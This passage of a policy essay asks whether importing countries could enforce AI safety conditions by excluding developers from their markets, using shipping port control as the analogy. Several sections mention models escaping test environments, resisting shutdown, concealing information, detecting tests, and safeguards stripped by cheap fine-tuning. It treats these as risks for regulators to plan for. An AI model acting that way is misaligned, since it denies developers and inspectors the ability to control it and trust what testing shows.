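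The true loss could be much smaller while computing capacity is scarce. Unlike a detained ship, which sits idle, a developer that loses its European customers can use the same chips to serve others. Anthropic paid for $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity in the third quarter, so it could also have saved money by buying less. In a year of weak demand, the true loss would be larger, because Anthropic would still owe for chips it wasn't using. Sacra puts its payments under purchase commitments and leases at $69.8 billion for the 12 months from September.

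Some Chinese developers differ from the one in the table. MiniMax, a Shanghai company, made about 73 per cent of its $79 million revenue abroad in 2025, according to Yicai's *MiniMax’s Stock Jumps After Chinese AI Startup's Annual Revenue More Than Doubles*. But it earns little on each sale. Sacra reports a gross profit of $20.8 million on revenue of $116.6 million in the first half of 2026. If the foreign share has not changed and half of it comes from the members' markets, exclusion would cost MiniMax about $15 million of gross profit a year. So even a company that depends heavily on foreign customers could lose less from exclusion than from complying with a $50 million rule. MiniMax's owners might pay to comply anyway, because they expect those markets to grow.

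### Stopping the money without stopping every user

A ship has to enter port to unload, but a model in a Virginia data centre can answer a question from a user in Lyon over the internet. No government can stop everyone in its country from reaching a foreign model, but to deter the developer it only has to cut off most of the revenue the developer earns there.

Much of that money passes through a few large companies. Eastmoney reports that about 47 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 sales came through partners such as Amazon and Google. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) lists Microsoft as a third reseller. These companies have data centres, staff and other business in the importing countries, so a regulator there can fine them for selling a banned model. Regulators can reach app stores and payment companies in a similar way.

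Revenue is also concentrated among large customers. In the year to September 2026, just over 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 provided 74 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. A bank that spends $100,000 a year on a banned model would have to hide the spending from its auditors. The developer could lose most of its income from the country even if millions of individuals kept using the model through disguised connections.

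Companies could still buy through a subsidiary in another country. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) describes this problem in American efforts to keep advanced AI from certain Chinese companies. OpenAI and Google supplied Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which was legal because the restrictions did not cover subsidiaries. A German carmaker could use the same route to buy access to a model that Germany had excluded. The Atlantic Council wants sellers to find out who owns their customers, including those who buy through a chain of resellers. An importing country could also forbid its own companies to use the model anywhere in their corporate groups, since it has more power over them than over foreign resellers.

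Fake accounts are harder to deal with. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 of them for nearly 29 million exchanges with its Claude models. If that is right, a large volume of use can get past a developer that wants to stop it. A developer banned from a market would have less reason to look for such accounts. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that cloud companies can identify customers who rent thousands of chips for a long training run more easily than customers who send a stream of small automated requests.

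### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, neither the developer nor a government that bans it controls who uses them. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on their own computers. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative may push people towards uses that nobody can monitor. The paper cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. The survey covers public tools in general, so it supports the argument only indirectly, but it shows how hard a ban is to enforce even inside one company.

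The most capable open-weight models are too large to run on an ordinary computer. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even heavily compressed, to half a byte per parameter, it would fill about 1,400 gigabytes, over 40 times the memory of a top consumer graphics card. Most users therefore rent it from a hosting company. Fireworks, an American host, offers it from servers in the United States. An importing country could order hosts on its territory to stop offering a model that failed its tests.

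If a host withdrew a model, that would protect the public from careless businesses and casual misuse. A criminal group with enough chips could still run the model, and smaller models, which need fewer chips, improve every year. The withdrawal would also put little pressure on a developer that earned nothing from that host.

An inspection of an open-weight model would need to be stricter in one respect. Before the developer publishes the weights, inspectors would have to test what the model can do with its safeguards removed. According to Gomes, researchers removed a model's safeguards through OpenAI's customisation service with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents, and the method also worked on an open-weight model. OpenAI can block such a method in its service, but nobody can do this for copies that people have already downloaded.

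### Harm before the first sale

An AI model can cause harm before anyone buys it. It may escape its test environment, thieves may steal its weights, or the developer may use it internally to write software that nobody checks properly. A market ban after a serious accident would punish the developer but would not undo the damage.

The members could make entry depend on the developer's conduct as well as its product. Port officers already do something like this when they check a shipping company's safety management and the crew's training. The EU's AI Act already requires developers to protect their models from attack and report serious incidents, and the members could add a rule on isolated test environments. Trager and colleagues note that trade restrictions usually concern the final product but can arguably also cover how it was made.

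The threat of losing a market is weaker if a developer is unlikely to be caught breaking the rules. A port officer can ask a ship's crew to start the fire pump, but a regulator in Brussels does not see the tests a developer runs in San Francisco. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on developers' own figures even for the computing power used in training, without an independent technical check. A developer can also make a model more capable after training by letting it work longer on each answer, which adds nothing to the training figure.

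Suppose the American developer in the table has only a 10 per cent chance of being caught. Its expected loss from a one-year exclusion is $200 million, well below the $500 million cost of complying. If the members excluded it for three years, the expected loss would be $600 million, and complying would be cheaper. But a three-year ban would also hurt the members' businesses, so the developer may doubt that they would impose it.

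Members could also punish concealment more heavily than the accident itself, much as American prosecutors charge shipowners over false oil records. They could give a developer a short ban for an accident it reported promptly and a long one if an employee or a victim revealed it first. They would need to protect and perhaps reward employees who come forward, since outsiders have few other ways of finding out.

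The threat of losing the members' markets applies only to companies that sell something there. This includes a developer that sells an older model in those markets and keeps its newest one in the laboratory, because the members can threaten to block sales of the older model.

### What a test can miss

An inspector can test whether a ship's fire door closes, but tests of an AI model are less conclusive. A model may behave well in thousands of tests and badly in a situation nobody thought to try, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

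According to Sacra, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its models may act in ways the company did not intend, for example by resisting shutdown or concealing information. Companies list many unlikely risks in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence of how often models do this. But a model that concealed information from its developer could also conceal it from a foreign inspector.

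Passing a test may be only weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous tendency, and a test detects it in 40 per cent of those models and never raises a false alarm. Of 100 models, ten are dangerous. The test catches four of them and passes 96 models, including the other six dangerous ones. A pass therefore lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 per cent to about 6 per cent.

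Deterrence is also harder with AI because a developer may not know that its model is dangerous, whereas a shipowner usually knows that a fire pump is broken and decides not to repair it. The threat of a ban can make a developer search harder for faults, but it can't make the developer fix one it hasn't found.

Port officers had far more success policing visible tanker equipment than hidden discharges, so importing markets could concentrate on things an inspector can check, such as whether outside experts tested the final version, whether the company records what its agents do, and whether it can shut them down quickly. But a company could pass all these checks and still release a dangerous model. Some tests of specific abilities are also more informative than a search for hidden aims. For example, if a model gives a tester working instructions for a weapon, the inspector has found a danger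 without needing to know the model's aims.

Cryptography may eventually help inspectors confirm that the model on sale is the one they tested. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that uses cryptography to show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. Sacra reports that the company calls it intermediate research and does not plan to use it. If such a method became affordable to run, an inspector in Seoul could make this check without entering an American data centre.

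### When the home state is also the largest market

Panama and Liberia register huge fleets but buy little of what the ships carry. Shipowners earn their money in other countries' ports, so those ports have strong leverage over them. But American AI companies earn much of their money at home. Two-thirds of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from the United States, and no group of importing countries can threaten that revenue.

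If the United States joined the agreement, the American developer in the table would have its whole $6 billion at stake. It would comply if its chance of being caught were above about 8 per cent, compared with 25 per cent without the United States. Adding a single member would therefore do more to encourage compliance than a large increase in inspections. For a Chinese developer that sells mainly at home, China's membership would matter most.

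A home government can also weaken the threat. It could give an excluded company public contracts to replace part of the lost income, or forbid the company from showing its model to foreign inspectors. Panama and Liberia could do little of this for a shipowner whose vessel was detained in Rotterdam.

Still, a company's interests are not the same as its government's. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice although American law did not require it. That is some evidence that the European market influences them, but signing a code is a much smaller burden than delaying an important model by six months. How they would respond to a very burdensome demand is unknown.

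### Who would suffer more from an exclusion?

Importing countries also lose when they ban a good model. Their companies have to use a worse one while competitors abroad use the best, and their hospitals and software firms may have built systems around the banned model.

Few countries could replace imported AI with their own. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in AI chip clusters and China about 15 per cent. A 2024 study found that only 39 countries hosted large public cloud centres, 30 of them with the chips that AI needs. Most countries that import AI could not even run a large open-weight model domestically for many users.

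A threat to exclude a model is more believable when the next best model is nearly as good. Suppose businesses in the members' markets gain $20 billion a year from the best model and would gain $18 billion from its closest rival. Excluding the best model's developer would cost them $2 billion a year. If excluding every American developer left them with a model worth $8 billion, they would lose $12 billion. The first threat is believable, and the second is much less so. This is a good reason to judge developers individually instead of banning all those from one country.

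Customers seem able to switch. Sacra writes that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models appear. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, reportedly moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began to compete with it. But a customer that has given an AI agent access to all its files and programs will find switching harder.

Importing countries would lose bargaining power if one company got far ahead. A model that found software weaknesses much better than any rival would be valuable to every bank and power company for defense, and a country that excluded it might become less safe. Importers have the most power while several developers offer models of similar quality, so they would do better to agree on conditions before one company takes a large lead.

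Governments could also use their own spending to influence developers. Hacker and colleagues suggest that states could become large enough buyers of AI to gain negotiating power, though they are unsure it would be worthwhile. A joint purchasing rule for hospitals, schools and ministries would be easier to introduce than a ban for everyone, and harder for a developer to challenge in court.

### What trade law allows

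Most countries have promised in the World Trade Organization (WTO) not to restrict foreign trade arbitrarily. A chatbot that a company runs in California for customers in France probably falls under the General Agreement on Trade in Services, which forbids members to favour one foreign country's services over another's. In sectors where a member has made commitments, the agreement also limits its power to ban services or favour domestic companies. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate how far trade law covers AI.

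Article XIV of the agreement allows measures necessary to protect public order or human life and health, as long as they are not arbitrary or a disguised way of protecting local companies. A judge would weigh how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think restrictions based on an internationally agreed standard would probably pass if they were effective.

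That condition could be hard to meet. If people can download a model freely, banning its developer may do little for safety. A judge may also ask why a filter or a warning would not have been enough. A temporary block on a model that gave repeated, documented help with a weapon would be much easier to defend than a ban on every model from a country without an AI law.

Antigua's case against the United States over internet gambling is the closest precedent. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the American bans on remote gambling were necessary to protect public morals or public order. It still ruled against the United States because the country had not shown that it applied the bans equally to American companies taking bets on horse races. An importing country that tested American models but exempted a local developer would risk losing for the same reason. France, for example, would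 need to hold Mistral, the Paris-based developer, to the same standard.

Accepting certificates from member states while fully testing other models also treats foreign companies differently. Article VII of the agreement permits such recognition, but other countries must have a fair chance to show that their certificates deserve it. A recognition agreement open to any country with competent testing would therefore be legally safer than one closed to new members.

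Article XIV bis contains a separate exception for essential security interests, but only in certain situations, such as supplying the military, war, or another emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled, on the matching clause for goods, that judges may check whether such a situation exists. The exception might cover restrictions on a model that could disable a power grid during a conflict, but it would be a weak defence for ordinary safety rules.

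### Retaliation is faster than a lawsuit

A developer's home government is more likely to threaten tariffs than to bring a WTO case, which takes years. Since December 2019, the WTO's Appellate Body has also had too few members to hear new appeals.

On 27 June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies, many of them American. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. That August, Trump threatened to impose new tariffs on countries that had digital taxes or regulations, and to limit exports of American chips to them. For a country that wants to run AI models at home, losing chips could be worse than losing access to one chatbot.

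The EU also has more money at stake than an AI developer does. EU countries sold goods worth roughly €530 billion to the United States in 2024. An extra one-percentage-point tariff on all of them would come to more than €5 billion a year, about what Anthropic might lose from a year's exclusion in the earlier estimate. American importers would pay part of that tariff, but a European government would still hear complaints from carmakers and drug companies that have nothing to do with AI.

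Countries that act together are harder to retaliate against, because the United States would have to punish several large trading partners at once and would hurt more of its own importers. It also helps if the conditions resemble rules that American states already apply, because a demand for an outside test is harder to present as an attack on American companies when California asks its developers for something similar. Neither prevents retaliation, so the members would have to decide beforehand how to support any country that Washington or Beijing singled out.

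### Sorting the cases

Exclusion would probably work against a company that sells a closed model to businesses, earns a large share of its profit in the members' markets and has close competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI come closest to this description. The condition would have to be fairly cheap to meet and easy to check, such as allowing an outside test, correcting a fault that two institutes had reproduced, or reporting accidents. A smaller exporter such as MiniMax might also comply if the members kept the cost of compliance low.

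If the developer could do without the members' customers, or could satisfy them with a separate version, the threat would merely split the market. A Chinese company that sells mostly at home would leave, much as tankers in the shadow fleet do without European ports. An American company might do the same if the members demanded a long delay worldwide and its own government promised to retaliate. The members would still get some protection from the models they admitted. But the rest of the world would use the other models, and a cyberattack launched with one could reach a member's hospitals.

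Exclusion would do nothing about weights people have already downloaded, military models, or a laboratory that is funded by the state and has no products abroad. It would do almost nothing about misconduct that members could not realistically discover. For an open-weight model, the threat can work only before the weights are published, and only if the developer has another product it wants to keep selling.
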